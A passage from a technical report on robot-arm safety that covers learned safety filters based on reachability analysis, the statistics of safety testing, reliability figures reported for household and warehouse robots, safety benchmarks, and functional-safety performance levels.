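Every barrier condition so far starts from a formula for a distance, a force or an energy. There is no good formula for failures such as spilled soup or a torn cloth, but people can easily recognise them in photographs, so researchers can train a network on labelled camera images to detect them. The network detects a failure only after it has happened, so a safety filter also needs Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to find the earlier states from which the failure is unavoidable.

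### Working backwards from a fallen glass

Suppose a glass is standing, tipping over or fallen, and the arm can either hold still or push. A standing glass stays up if the arm holds still and starts to tip if the arm pushes. A tipping glass falls whatever the arm does, and a fallen glass stays down. An engineer gives each state s a margin ℓ(s), which is negative only if the state is itself a failure.

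The value V(s) is the lowest margin that will occur from s onwards if the arm always takes the safest action. It satisfies

V(s) = min{ℓ(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a))}

where f(s, a) is the state that follows s after action a. The maximum selects the best action, and the minimum keeps the worst moment. A computer starts with V = ℓ and applies the equation to every state until nothing changes.

| State | Margin ℓ | V after one pass | V after two passes |
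|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Tipping | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Fallen | −1 | −1 | −1 |

After one pass, the value of the tipping state drops from 1 to −1, because the only state that can follow it is a fallen glass. The standing glass keeps its value because the arm can always hold still. A safety filter needs only these values. If a policy proposes a push, the filter holds the arm still instead, because the push would lead to a state with a negative value.

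The result depends on what the arm can do. If the arm could steady a tipping glass, the value of that state would be min{1, 2} = 1, and the filter would allow the push.

### Reachability inside a learned world model

A table works for three states, but not for an arm handling a bag of sweets. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) replaces the table with a world model. This is a network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how each action changes those numbers. A classifier trained on labelled images supplies the margin ℓ. The backward calculation runs entirely on predicted latent states, so the arm doesn't have to spill anything while the filter learns.

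In their hardware experiment, a latent state consists of 98,304 numbers, so another network has to approximate V by reinforcement learning. To make the repeated updates settle on a single answer, the researchers add a discount factor γ just below 1:

V(s) = (1 − γ)ℓ(s) + γ min{ℓ(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a))}

Discounting limits how far ahead the filter can detect danger. Suppose a fall is unavoidable, the fallen state has a margin of −1, and every state before it has a margin of 1. The value n steps before the fall is then 1 − 2γⁿ. If γ is 0.9, the value is positive seven or more steps before the fall, so the filter would treat those states as safe even though the fall is unavoidable. If γ is 0.9999, the value is negative even 6,900 steps before the fall.

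In one simulated task, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. In one run where the red blocks fell, the classifier flagged only the final image, at step 28. The value function was already negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip. Over 50 trials, a block toppled in 20 percent with the filter and 36 percent without it. The arm lifted the green block safely in all the others.

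Nakamura and colleagues also checked the approximation on a simulated vehicle simple enough for an exact solution. They tested 250 starting states from which the exact controller could avoid an obstacle. The image-based filter avoided it from 240 of them, and a filter that received the vehicle's true position avoided it from 246. A filter trained on data without right turns classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle.

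A real Franka arm had to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The training data consisted of 1,000 runs of random motion, 150 careful grasps and 150 spills, which the researchers labelled by hand. They deliberately trained a bad policy, which lifted the bag by its closed end. It spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. Without the filter, the policy often spilled about 85 percent of the Skittles, while three of the four spills with the filter involved a single Skittle.

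The filter also prevented spills when the Skittles bags were new colours and when a black cloth covered the table. It failed with bags of Classic and Peanut M&M's, which are stiffer. With the Classic bag, it began to intervene before the spill, but too late to prevent it. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image encoder worked on the new bags but that the predicted motion was wrong. A general-purpose arm will often face this problem, because a full coffee pot can look exactly like an empty one.

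### Treating unfamiliar situations as failures

Outside its training data, a world model can predict that a dangerous action is safe. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car that drives into a forbidden region missing from the training data. In the predicted images, the car suddenly jumps to a safe place. The backward calculation makes such errors worse because it always selects the action with the best predicted outcome, and an action can look best only because the prediction is wrong.

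Their filter adds a small ensemble of networks, five in the robot-arm experiments, which all predict the next latent state. They tend to agree where they have had plenty of data and disagree where they haven't. The researchers calculate a disagreement score u that leaves out the randomness each network already expects, and change the margin to

min{ℓ, κ(ε − u)}

where ε is a threshold and κ a positive constant. An unfamiliar state now counts as a failure, just like a fallen tower, and the backward calculation also keeps the arm out of states that lead to it. If even the backup action has too high a disagreement score, the robot can stop and wait for a person.

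The researchers set the threshold ε by conformal prediction. For a real robot that plays Jenga, they used 30 calibration runs to choose a value that should trigger no alarm in at least 90 percent of the steps in at least 90 percent of new runs under familiar conditions. This guarantee limits false alarms but not missed ones, because a threshold too high to ever trigger would also satisfy it.

In the Jenga experiment, a Franka arm had to pull a block from a tower without knocking the tower down. The researchers replayed 50 recorded motions that had made the tower collapse. It collapsed in 82 percent of the replays with the older filter and 8 percent with the new one. A replayed motion doesn't adapt to the filter's corrections, so the replays tested whether the tower stayed up, not whether the robot could still finish its move. The blocks were always in nearly the same arrangement. The filter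 can detect an unfamiliar arrangement, but it can't reliably keep the tower standing in that case.

The researchers also tested the filter on dynamics it had not been trained for, using a simulated task of pulling the middle block out of a stack of three. In the harder version, they varied the blocks' size, weight and friction.

| Version of the task | Outcome | No filter | Older filter | New filter |
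|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard blocks | Failed | 41% | 30% | 20% |
| Standard blocks | Completed safely | 58% | 68% | 72% |
| Varied blocks | Failed | 52% | 49% | 22% |
| Varied blocks | Completed safely | 48% | 51% | 64% |

With varied blocks, the older filter hardly reduced failures, while the new one more than halved them but overrode the policy in about 40 percent of steps. Seo and colleagues state that the new filter does not formally guarantee zero failures, and that predictions can be wrong even in situations that count as familiar.

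### Safety rules in ordinary language

A filter trained only to prevent spills has not learned to keep the arm away from a vase that the owner wants left alone. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) trains one filter that takes its rule as a sentence, such as "avoid the milk box". The vision-language part of π0.5 combines the camera images, the sentence and the robot's joint data into one latent state, and a critic network estimates how safe a proposed action is under that rule. If the action scores too low, the software samples alternatives and, among those that pass, carries out the one closest to the original.

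They tested the filter in simulation, on 50 scenes per task, with a controller that ignored the rules.

| Task | Rule followed, no filter | Rule followed, filter | Task success, no filter | Task success, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place a block, avoid named objects | 24% | 54% | 100% | 40% |
| Wipe up dirt, avoid named objects | 16% | 28% | 62% | 6% |
| Stack three blocks in a given order | 0% | 80% | 0% | 52% |
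| Stack four blocks in a given order | 0% | 64% | 0% | 0% |

Block stacking gave the best results, although the arm never finished a stack of four. In the placing task, the arm still hit a forbidden object in 46 percent of scenes. Poor vision doesn't seem to be the reason, because a version of the filter that received exact object positions from the simulator had the same collision rate. In the wiping task, however, exact positions reduced the collision rate from 72 to 48 percent.

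The researchers tested whether the filter follows the sentence or just avoids everything. They put one forbidden and one permitted object in each scene and steered the arm towards each in turn. They then repeated the test with objects absent from the filter's training data, such as a moka pot.

| Task | Objects | Hit the forbidden object | Touched the permitted object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing | Familiar | 26% | 74% |
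| Placing | New | 52% | 60% |
| Wiping | Familiar | 38% | 56% |
| Wiping | New | 56% | 70% |

The rule made little difference to what the arm touched when the placing task involved new objects. New colours caused no problem for stacks of three blocks, and the arm followed the order in 82 percent of scenes. For stacks of four, new colours lowered the rate from 64 to 44 percent. When the researchers replaced two blocks in the stacks of three with cylinders in new colours, the arm followed the order in 72 percent of scenes.

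All of these unseen rules are training rules with a new object, colour or shape. The study gives no evidence that a filter trained on "avoid the milk box" could follow "don't spill the coffee". Tabbara and colleagues say that their filter is limited to the types of rules it was trained on and doesn't guarantee that the arm follows any rule.

Such a filter needs a failure signal for each rule during training. Here, the simulator supplied that signal by calculating a distance, so training still relied on the formula that learning was supposed to replace. A vision-language model could instead provide the signal by classifying images, so the researchers tested eleven of them on 250 images of failures and 250 harmless ones. The most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, detected 56.4 percent of the failures and classified 95.2 percent of the harmless images as safe. Another model detected 85.6 percent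 of the failures but raised a false alarm on nearly two thirds of the harmless images. Two models classified every image as safe. Newer models may well do better.

### What *Pixels to Proofs* proves

*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) presents a theorem for control from camera images. Its world model compresses each image into as few as 5 to 12 numbers, and the latent state includes these numbers and their most recent changes. A planner chooses a series of actions and calculates a reachable set, or tube, around the predicted latent states. The tube contains every series of latent states that prediction errors within a given bound could produce. The planner looks for plans whose whole tube avoids a learned danger region and stays within a region of familiar latent states.

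It relies on three quantities, all calibrated by conformal prediction.

| Calibrated quantity | Data | What the calibration supports |
|---|---|---|
| Size of one-step prediction errors | Steps from expert runs | A new error stays within the bound at a chosen rate |
| Threshold of the danger classifier | Rendered images of violations | The classifier catches a new violation at a chosen rate |
| Extent of familiar territory | Latent states from expert runs | The region contains about 90 percent of such states |

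By the theorem, the latent states have a probability of at least 1 − δ of staying inside the tube for all T steps of a plan. To prove this, the researchers allow each step to break its error bound with a probability of at most δ/T. For a 10-step plan and a δ of 10 percent, that is 1 percent per step. The chance that any step breaks its bound is then at most 10 percent, even if the errors at different steps are related.

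The calibration data came from expert runs. A planner that detours around obstacles may move quite differently, which would violate the exchangeability that conformal prediction usually assumes. The proof also treats the learned model as linear near the planned path and doesn't separately account for the error in this approximation.

For a task in which two arms move a rope over an obstacle, the researchers set the permitted error rate to 0.4. If that rate applies to a whole plan, the theorem guarantees only a 60 percent chance of staying in the tube. Each plan covers 10 steps, or half a second at the training data's recording rate, and the planner replans at every step. The theorem therefore does not directly bound the probability of finishing the whole task safely.

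In simulation, the planner did much better than this weak guarantee. The table shows the share of runs that broke no rule. The Hamilton-Jacobi filter is the researchers' own version of Nakamura and colleagues' method.

| Task | No safety constraints | Hamilton-Jacobi filter | Constraints without a tube | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-joint arm, one range of postures forbidden | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
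| Moving a cube, gripper kept below 9 cm | 0% | 0% | 31% | 94% |
| Moving a rope over an obstacle | 54% | 37% | 69% | 100% |

The tube made a large difference on the cube and rope tasks. On the rope task, the learned Hamilton-Jacobi filter performed worse than no filter, which illustrates that a backup policy can itself cause failures.

Nath and colleagues also had two real Kuka arms stretch a rope to match a goal image, but they used the planner without its safety constraints, so they have not tested the guarantee on a real robot.

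A proof about a learned model, like any safety proof, covers only what the model contains. The three-state calculation proves that a standing glass is safe as long as the arm holds still, but the glass can fall if someone bumps the table.

The theorem in *Pixels to Proofs* is closer to the real world than that, because its error term is the difference between the predicted latent state and the one that the encoder computes from the next real image. If the assumptions hold, the theorem therefore covers the encoder's output during real operation. But the latent state may omit physical facts that matter for safety, such as whether a pot contains coffee that could scald someone. If a full pot and an empty pot produce the same image, they produce the same latent state, and no classifier that uses only this state can tell them apart.

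A proof of safety in the real world would also need a bound on what the encoder leaves out and a classifier that catches the dangerous states a planner reaches. The calibration covers violations drawn from the same source as the calibration images. But a planner searches for plans that pass the classifier, so it may reach dangerous states that the classifier mistakes for safe ones.

### How accurate the model has to be

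*Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) measures how good a world model has to be by starting with a perfect one. In a simulated kitchen, the filter can use the simulator itself to predict what each motion will do.

π0.5 generates its motions partly at random, so it can propose several from the same state. The filter copies the simulator's state and tries out the first proposal, which lasts half a second. If nothing goes wrong, the robot carries out the first quarter of a second and asks for new proposals. Otherwise, the filter tries 15 more proposals and selects the one with the fewest violations. If all 16 are unsafe, it also tries two fallback motions, which lift the hand by about 2 centimetres, either straight up or slightly away from the nearest object. The limits on force, tilt and moved objects mostly follow SafeVLA-Bench.

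On LIBERO-10, a set of simulated household tasks, the filter raised the share of safe episodes from 70.5 to 94.0 percent. Task success fell from 88.0 to 83.0 percent, but the share of episodes that were both safe and successful rose from 62.0 to 81.5 percent. Safety improved in all eight combinations of policy and benchmark, by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points. But even with a perfect model, another policy, π0-FAST, was safe in only 63.4 percent of LIBERO-10 episodes, up from 40.4 percent.

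Bolla then trained six critic networks to predict which motions would cause a violation. AUROC, a standard score for such predictions, is the probability that a critic rates a random unsafe case as more dangerous than a random safe one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across all situations, the critics scored up to 0.864, but a critic that received only the state, not the proposed motion, scored as well as the best of the others. The critics had learned which situations are dangerous, for instance when the hand is close to a glass.

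A filter that selects among proposals must predict which motion will knock the glass over. When the critics compared the 16 proposals from a single state, they scored only 0.551 to 0.560. Other learned models scored at most about 0.57. Cosmos Policy, a video model, predicted the positions of disturbed objects with a median error of 6.5 millimetres, compared with 5.8 millimetres from assuming that nothing would move.

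### Millimetres and friction

Even the exact simulator is much less useful if it starts from slightly wrong object positions. Bolla added random errors to the positions of objects the robot wasn't touching. A median error of 3.18 millimetres removed 70 percent of the safety gain on LIBERO-Spatial, a set of tasks that vary the layout of objects, and 34 percent on LIBERO-10. The LIBERO-10 loss is uncertain because the error range with wrong positions overlaps the range with exact positions.

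Part of the loss comes from the rule that objects may not move more than 5 millimetres. If the position error alone exceeds this limit, the filter registers a violation as having already happened and can't flag a new one. Without this effect, the losses were 39 and 21 percent.

As position errors grow, the simulator gets worse at choosing between motions before it gets worse at detecting danger. In a separate test on saved states from LIBERO-Spatial, with a median position error of 2.35 millimetres, it still detected unsafe first proposals well, with a score of 0.95. But when both safe and unsafe proposals were available, it picked a safe one only 61 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent with exact positions and 28 percent for a random choice.

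Some errors can also be large enough to matter even when the median is small. A network that estimated positions from images had a median error of 0.56 millimetres on objects that weren't part of the task, but a tenth of its errors on those objects exceeded 3.4 millimetres. On the objects the robot was handling, a tenth exceeded 19.5 millimetres. The safety rate was 6.5 percentage points lower with this network than with random errors of a similar median.

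Friction matters even more for partly known dynamics. On LIBERO-10, the simulator picked a safe proposal 82 percent of the time despite a position error of 9.42 millimetres. With correct positions, the rate was 69 percent when friction was set 10 percent too low and 64 percent when it was set 10 percent too high. A random choice would have been safe 44 percent of the time. In a kitchen, a friction estimate that was off by only 10 percent would be a good one. The greasy plate in the earlier grip example had 60 percent less friction than the clean one.

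Fallback motions can avoid some of this problem. When Bolla's filter skipped the ranking and tried only the two fallbacks after an unsafe first proposal, its safety rate came within 0.8 percentage points of the full filter's on LIBERO-Spatial and 3.5 on LIBERO-10. This may help explain why the filters from Nakamura and colleagues and from Seo and colleagues worked on real arms. Those filters switch to a backup policy trained to avoid failure, so they don't have to rank a general policy's nearly identical proposals. However, Bolla's filter still used the exact simulator to decide when a fallback was better, so it isn't known how well a learned critic would make that decision.

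The poor ranking scores may also partly reflect the training data. Only 1,641 of the 46,202 training decisions included both safe and unsafe proposals, and all of them came from one policy. A network needs decisions like these to learn to choose between proposals, and Bolla expects that more of them might help. Some position-error results are based on as few as 12 or 18 decisions.

The study ran entirely in simulation, where a filter can copy the state of the world exactly and try again. Even there, the filter was too slow for real time. When the first proposal was unsafe, it took 5 to 8 seconds on an eight-core machine to choose a quarter of a second of motion.

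## What testing can show and how reliable current robots are

Engineers can test a robot arm even if they don't trust any model of it, because trials don't require an equation of motion or a bound on friction. They have the arm perform a task repeatedly, such as clearing a breakfast table, and count how often it hurts someone. The count includes injuries caused by conditions that a proof might leave out, such as a worn gearbox or steam on a camera lens, provided those conditions occur during the trials.

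### The rule of three

Suppose each trial ends in harm with the same unknown probability p, whatever happened in the other trials. A harmless trial has a probability of 1 − p, so n harmless trials in a row have a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a long run without harm would be a remarkable coincidence. The usual 95 percent upper limit is the value of p at which this coincidence would have a probability of only 5 percent:

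(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, an arm that has cleared 100 tables without hurting anyone might still hurt someone at up to 3 percent of tables. After 10 tables, the exact limit is 26 percent, and the rule gives an approximate limit of 30 percent.

The typical robot demonstration Kim describes, with between ten and a hundred trials, can't do better than that. Huang and colleagues' filtered arms made 240 attempts without a collision, which gives an upper limit of 1.25 percent on the collision rate if all the policies and tasks are pooled. For any one policy on one task, 20 collision-free attempts give an upper limit of 14 percent.

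Each harmful event during the trials raises the limit.

| Harmful events in n trials | 95 percent upper limit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n |
| 1 | 4.7/n |
| 2 | 6.3/n |
| 5 | 10.5/n |

A limit of 3 in a million isn't a proof, but it would be good enough for many purposes. In practice, though, it's hard to run anywhere near a million trials.

### One dangerous failure per million hours

For an arm that works all day, counting hours makes more sense. If dangerous failures happen at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of none in t hours is e^(−λt), and the same argument gives an upper limit of 3/t on λ when none occur in that time.

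Suppose a robot must have fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, roughly the target that safety standards set for protective functions. Showing this takes about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. A fleet of 100 robots working 20 hours a day collects 2,000 hours a day, so the test lasts 1,500 days, or just over four years. If one dangerous failure happens during the test, the fleet needs 4.7 million hours in total, which takes about six and a half years.

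An arm that meets the safety target can also fail the test. If its true rate is one dangerous failure per 10 million hours, ten times lower than the target, it still has a 26 percent chance of at least one such failure during the 3 million hours of testing. Its rate would have to be about 58 times lower than the target for it to have a 95 percent chance of passing.

Staged trials can shorten the test. Suppose people stumble against the arm at most once per 1,000 hours, and at most one stumble in 1,000 causes an injury. Stumbles then cause at most one injury per million hours. Engineers could show the injury rate per stumble with 3,000 staged stumbles by a crash-test dummy, which might take weeks instead of years. However, they would also have to measure how often people stumble in actual use, make the dummy fall realistically, and repeat the exercise for every other kind of accident they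 can think of.

Simulated hours are even easier to accumulate, but they put an upper bound only on the simulated arm's failure rate. In Bolla's experiments, a 10 percent friction error spoiled many of the filter's choices, which suggests that the real arm's rate could be quite different.

### New tasks, new homes and new software

The limit of 3/n applies to conditions like those of the test. Suppose the fleet completes its 3 million hours without a failure but handles hot liquids for only 1 percent of that time. The test then includes only 30,000 hours with hot liquids, so the limit for that task is one dangerous failure per 10,000 hours. If a café uses the arm to pour coffee for half of its working day, pouring could cause up to 50 dangerous failures per million working hours and still be consistent with the test results.

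Repeated trials in the same home provide less evidence of reliability than they seem to. Some homes may contain a hazard for the robot, such as a glass table that its cameras can't see. If robots work in 30 homes without encountering such a hazard, up to about 10 percent of all homes could still contain one. This limit is the same whether the robots spent a day or a year in each home.

Software updates are a bigger problem for learned policies because, strictly speaking, the count of operating hours restarts at zero with every new version. Physical Intelligence says it can rapidly update the models it offers through the cloud. With monthly updates, the fleet of 100 robots would collect 60,000 hours per version, enough to show a rate of at most one dangerous failure per 20,000 hours. To show at most one per million hours before the next update, the company would need 5,000 robots.

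A safety filter helps here if its proof assumes nothing about the policy, because the proof then still holds after the policy is updated. Test results for the filter's brakes and cameras also still apply, but only in part, because the new policy may put the arm into situations that the old one rarely reached.

### Failed chores in 30 unfamiliar homes

The best recent figures for household robots measure completed chores, not injuries. In September 2026 the company Figure presented Helix 2.5, an AI model that controls its humanoid robot Figure 03. Adcock (2026), the company's founder, announced that Figure had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had the robot work there without new training. A post on a Korean developer forum, PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), reproduces the chore counts from Figure's own chart. Figure compared Helix 2.5 with a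 model that had the same design and task data but no pretraining on Figure's large dataset of human activity.

| Chore | What counted as success | Helix 2.5 | Without pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | All four folded and in the basket | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Tidying toys | All 13 to 15 in the basket | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| Making a bed | Both pillows and both duvet corners in place, duvet spread out | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
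| Total | | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

These criteria are strict. If the robot succeeded or failed with each toy independently, a 40 percent chance of collecting about 14 toys would mean about a 94 percent chance of collecting each one. The towel result would likewise mean an 89 percent chance per towel. A user who doesn't mind picking up the last toy might be happier with the robot than the 56 percent suggests.

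The test is also strong evidence about how the robot performs in unfamiliar homes, because Figure collected no data in the test homes and kept the test toys, towels and bedding out of the task data. However, the robot had practised all three chores elsewhere and used a separate fixed version of the model for each, so the result doesn't cover chores it has never practised.

The success rate can't be converted into a rate of harm because the 183 failures combine safety interventions with task errors. PyTorchKR explains that a trial counted as a failure if somebody had to intervene for safety or if a folded towel missed the basket.

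The test was also far too short to show that harm is rare. The time limits were one minute per toy, three minutes per towel, and one minute for each pillow and each side of the duvet, so all 420 trials together presumably lasted no more than about 72 hours. Even if nobody had needed to intervene in that time, the 95 percent upper limit on the rate of dangerous failures would be one per 24 hours of operation.

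### Robots that work for paying customers

Robots have a better record in places that people can arrange to suit them. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) assessed robots on specific tasks for the research group Epoch AI. The table combines some of its figures with one figure from Physical Intelligence (2026), which published reports by two of its customers, the robot companies Ultra and Weave.

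| Robot and task | Reported result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robots picking varied items | Over 99% reliable, possibly 99.9% | Interviews with roboticists |
| CATL humanoids plugging connectors into battery packs | 99% reliable | Company claim |
| Ultra's robots packing customer orders | 96.4% autonomy | One full shift |
| Figure humanoid sorting packages | 95% accuracy | One-hour uncut video |
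| Physical Intelligence's robots on difficult tasks such as turning a key | About 52% reliable | Average over several tasks |

The percentages have different denominators, so we can't use them to rank the robots. Ultra doesn't define autonomy, but Weave measures it as a share of total time. If Ultra does the same, people controlled its robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. A warehouse robot that attempts 150 picks an hour and succeeds at 99.9 percent of them would fail about once every seven hours.

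Most of these failures are harmless. For example, a remote worker who helps Weave's robot with a badly folded shirt is not preventing an injury. Weave reports that including its own data in the model's pretraining halved the number of interventions per load of laundry, which is good for its costs but is little evidence about safety.

A clean safety record can depend on human supervision and the workplace as well as on the robot. Ultra's robots have a remote team that steps in when the model has trouble. If that team stopped nine out of ten dangerous motions, the same robots would cause ten times as much harm without it. Amazon's Vulcan, one of the best warehouse robots in Rivière and Denain's report, works in a zone without people, so its record isn't evidence of how safe it would be near them.

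Some reports omit the number of failures. Fox (2026), in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*, reports that an earlier Figure humanoid handled more than 90,000 parts at a BMW factory, but doesn't say how many it dropped or how often someone had to stop it. If none of those parts had led to an injury, the upper limit on the injury rate would be one per 30,000 parts.

Rivière and Denain estimate that a home robot with over 90 percent reliability at laundry and cleaning could find a large market, even at around $20,000. That seems plausible if the failures are minor, such as shirts left unfolded, but a robot that scalds someone every week could also meet this standard.

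### Safety benchmarks

*ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) criticises earlier benchmarks for using occasional collisions as a rough measure of safety or inferring safety from task success. Newer benchmarks measure safety separately from task success, mostly in simulation, where nobody gets hurt and a computer can record every force.

SafeVLA-Bench turns each of its limits into a formula that must hold at every moment of a run. The formula also gives each run a margin, which measures how far the run stayed within the limit or exceeded it. With a force limit of 200 newtons, a run that peaks at 190 newtons has a margin of 10, and one that peaks at 260 has a margin of −60. Margins make small samples more informative. Ten runs that all peaked at 190 newtons should worry an engineer more than ten that peaked at 50, although none of the 20 broke the limit.

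Fan and colleagues applied their limits to 27 combinations of policy and benchmark. On RoboCasa-365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, between 38 and 56 percent of successful runs broke at least one limit. A run can break a limit by nudging a cereal box 6 millimetres, so these percentages aren't injury rates.

LIBERO-Safety tests a wider range of dangers. It has 75 tasks in five groups, with three levels of difficulty:

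| Group | What the robot has to do | Hardest level |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping | Hold an object at a safe place | Objects in unfamiliar orientations |
| Working with people | Interact with a simulated person at safe speeds | Reworded instructions |
| Cluttered table | Avoid obstacles | Obstacles with new shapes |
| Hands in mid-air | Avoid a hand that is holding something | New objects in unfamiliar hand poses |
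| Dangerous instructions | Recognise and refuse them | Subtle traps |

*LIBERO-Safety* provides 19,664 collision-free demonstrations for training, but none for the hardest level or for the dangerous instructions, so 35 of the 75 tasks are new to the models at test time. This tests whether safe behaviour carries over to new situations, which a simple trial count does not measure. However, the simulated hands don't flinch or grab at a falling glass, and friction takes only the values set in the simulator.

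### Proofs whose assumptions fail

A safety theorem doesn't help when its assumptions fail, as VLPSA's remaining collisions showed, and some assumptions fail for reasons unrelated to the arm's dynamics. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (Grover, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) surveys what happens when large AI models run on a robot's own computer. A VLA repeatedly loads large amounts of data from memory and competes with the cameras and other sensors for memory access, which can cause sudden delays that make the controller miss its deadlines. During long operation, the processor can overheat and slow down, and the sensors' calibration and clocks gradually drift.

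A safety proof typically assumes a fixed limit on delay. If a camera's clock runs 50 milliseconds behind the arm's, a hand moving at 1.6 metres per second is 8 centimetres from the position the software calculates. That is more than the 5-centimetre measurement error in the earlier separation-distance example, so the arm may start braking too late even if its brakes work perfectly.

Short trials can easily miss this kind of failure, because a robot that folds towels for 12 minutes has little time to overheat or drift. An engineer can reduce the risk by running the safety filter on its own processor and stopping the arm when a measurement is too old. Grover and colleagues also favour designs that separate fast control from slower reasoning.

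### Bounds much looser than the observed safety

A robot can also be far safer than anyone can prove. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (November 2026) presented a training method for policies that should stay within safety limits with a chosen probability in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a humanoid robot in simulation to walk, squat and crawl, and a small drone to avoid obstacles. The policies then ran on real robots without further training, and the drone avoided obstacles that approached it.

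In simulation, the method broke the safety limits much less often than ordinary reinforcement learning and performed similarly on the tasks. On the squatting task, ordinary training did about as well when it included a well-chosen penalty for unsafe behaviour. But the right penalty size varied a lot between tasks, and Mestres and colleagues saw no clear way to choose it in advance.

Their theorem says that, with high probability, every policy produced during training stays close to the required level of safety. It needs a minimum number of simulated episodes, N, before each update of the policy. The most demanding part of that requirement is

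N ≥ 2dB² ln(4d/δ)/ε²

where d is the number of adjustable values in the policy, B limits the size of the gradient estimates used for the update, ε is the permitted estimation error, and δ is the permitted chance that the estimates for one update are worse than that. For illustration, take a small network with 100,000 adjustable values, a B of 1 and an ε of 0.01. For 99 percent confidence over 1,000 updates, δ has to be 0.00001. The formula then requires about 49 billion episodes per update.

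Mestres and colleagues say that their experiments fail to meet this requirement and some of the other assumptions. They describe the guarantees as "loose compared to the safety achieved in practice".

Their analysis also limits the probability that an episode contains any unsafe moment by limiting the expected number of unsafe time steps. This bound is valid because every unsafe episode contains at least one such step, but it can be loose because an episode may contain many. The humanoid's policy acts 50 times per second, so if the robot squats too low for one second in one of every 1,000 episodes, there are 50 unsafe steps per 1,000 episodes. The bound then allows for up to 5 percent of episodes being unsafe, when the true figure is 0.1 percent.

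A loose bound is a much smaller problem than a false assumption. A loose bound may make the robot move more cautiously than necessary or leave the engineer without a useful number, but it is still true. If an assumption is false, the proven bound can be far too low, and the engineer can't detect this from the proof. Mestres and colleagues' experiments have both problems, so their robots' good behaviour is evidence for the trained policies rather than for the theorem.

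### Adding up the risk

Proof and testing can be combined in one calculation. In any hour of operation, either all the assumptions of the proof hold throughout or at least one of them breaks. Therefore

P(harm) ≤ P(an assumption breaks) + P(harm while all assumptions hold)

The first term is pessimistic because it counts every hour with a broken assumption as harmful. The proof limits only the second term, and only for the harms it covers. If the proof covers only collisions, it doesn't limit scalds from a gently tipped coffee pot, which still count in the second term.

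The chance that at least one assumption breaks is no more than the sum of the chances for each assumption, even if the failures are related. The numbers below, for a kitchen arm, are invented to illustrate the calculation.

| Source of risk | Affected hours per million (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Perception: the cameras miss a person or an object | 1,000 |
| Model error: load, friction or tracking error exceeds its bound | 50 |
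| Hardware: a brake, sensor or processor fails | 1 |
| Harm while all assumptions hold, such as a scald | 10 |
| Upper limit on the total | 1,061 |

The total is about one harmful hour in 940, and perception accounts for 94 percent of it. Improving the other terms hardly matters until the cameras get better:

| Change | New total per million hours |
|---|---|
| Hardware that never fails | 1,060 |
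| A model whose error bounds always hold | 1,011 |
| Ten times fewer perception failures | 161 |
| A second, separate sensor system | 112 |

The last row assumes that 5 percent of perception failures affect both systems, for example because steam from a kettle covers all the lenses. These shared failures contribute 50 per million hours, while independent failures of both systems in the same hour contribute only 1. Model error is then about as important as perception failures.

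Perception won't be the largest source of risk for every robot. In Agarwal's experiment, most of the remaining collisions happened even with perfect perception. When an arm carries greasy plates, the lower limit on friction is probably the assumption most likely to fail.

The total is also too high, because most broken assumptions do no harm. For example, a camera can fail to detect a hand while the arm is at the other end of the table. If harm follows from one in 100 perception failures, one in 10 model errors and half of all hardware faults, the total falls from 1,061 to 25.5 per million hours. Perception failures and the harms outside the proof each account for 10 of the 25.5. But the engineer must estimate these fractions from tests, since the proof no longer applies once an assumption breaks.

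Some of the terms are much easier to test than harm itself. Running 100 robots for a day and a half is enough to show that perception fails less than once per 1,000 hours, provided no failures occur and a second set of sensors would have detected any. Showing that it fails less than once per million hours would again take 1,500 days.

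## What standards and law require, and what a guarantee would change in deployment

Manufacturers use the methods of functional safety to calculate how often a safety sensor will fail, rather than running 100 robots for 1,500 days before they sell it. Functional safety is the engineering discipline of setting a limit on how often a protective function may fail dangerously and verifying that a design meets it.

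A protective function includes everything needed for the protection to work. A protective stop, for example, needs a sensor that detects the person, a computer that triggers the stop and brakes that stop the arm. The function has failed dangerously if it would no longer stop the arm when someone reaches in front of it. Such a failure injures nobody until someone reaches in, so a self-test that finds the fault before then prevents the injury.

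### How rarely a protective function may fail

The standard ISO 13849-1 sorts protective functions into five performance levels (PL).

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours | Average time to a dangerous failure, in continuous operation |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10 to 100 | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 to 10 | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 1 to 3 | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 0.1 to 1 | 114 to 1,140 years |
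| e | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

A related standard, IEC 62061, uses safety integrity levels (SIL) instead, and SIL 2 covers the same range as PL d.

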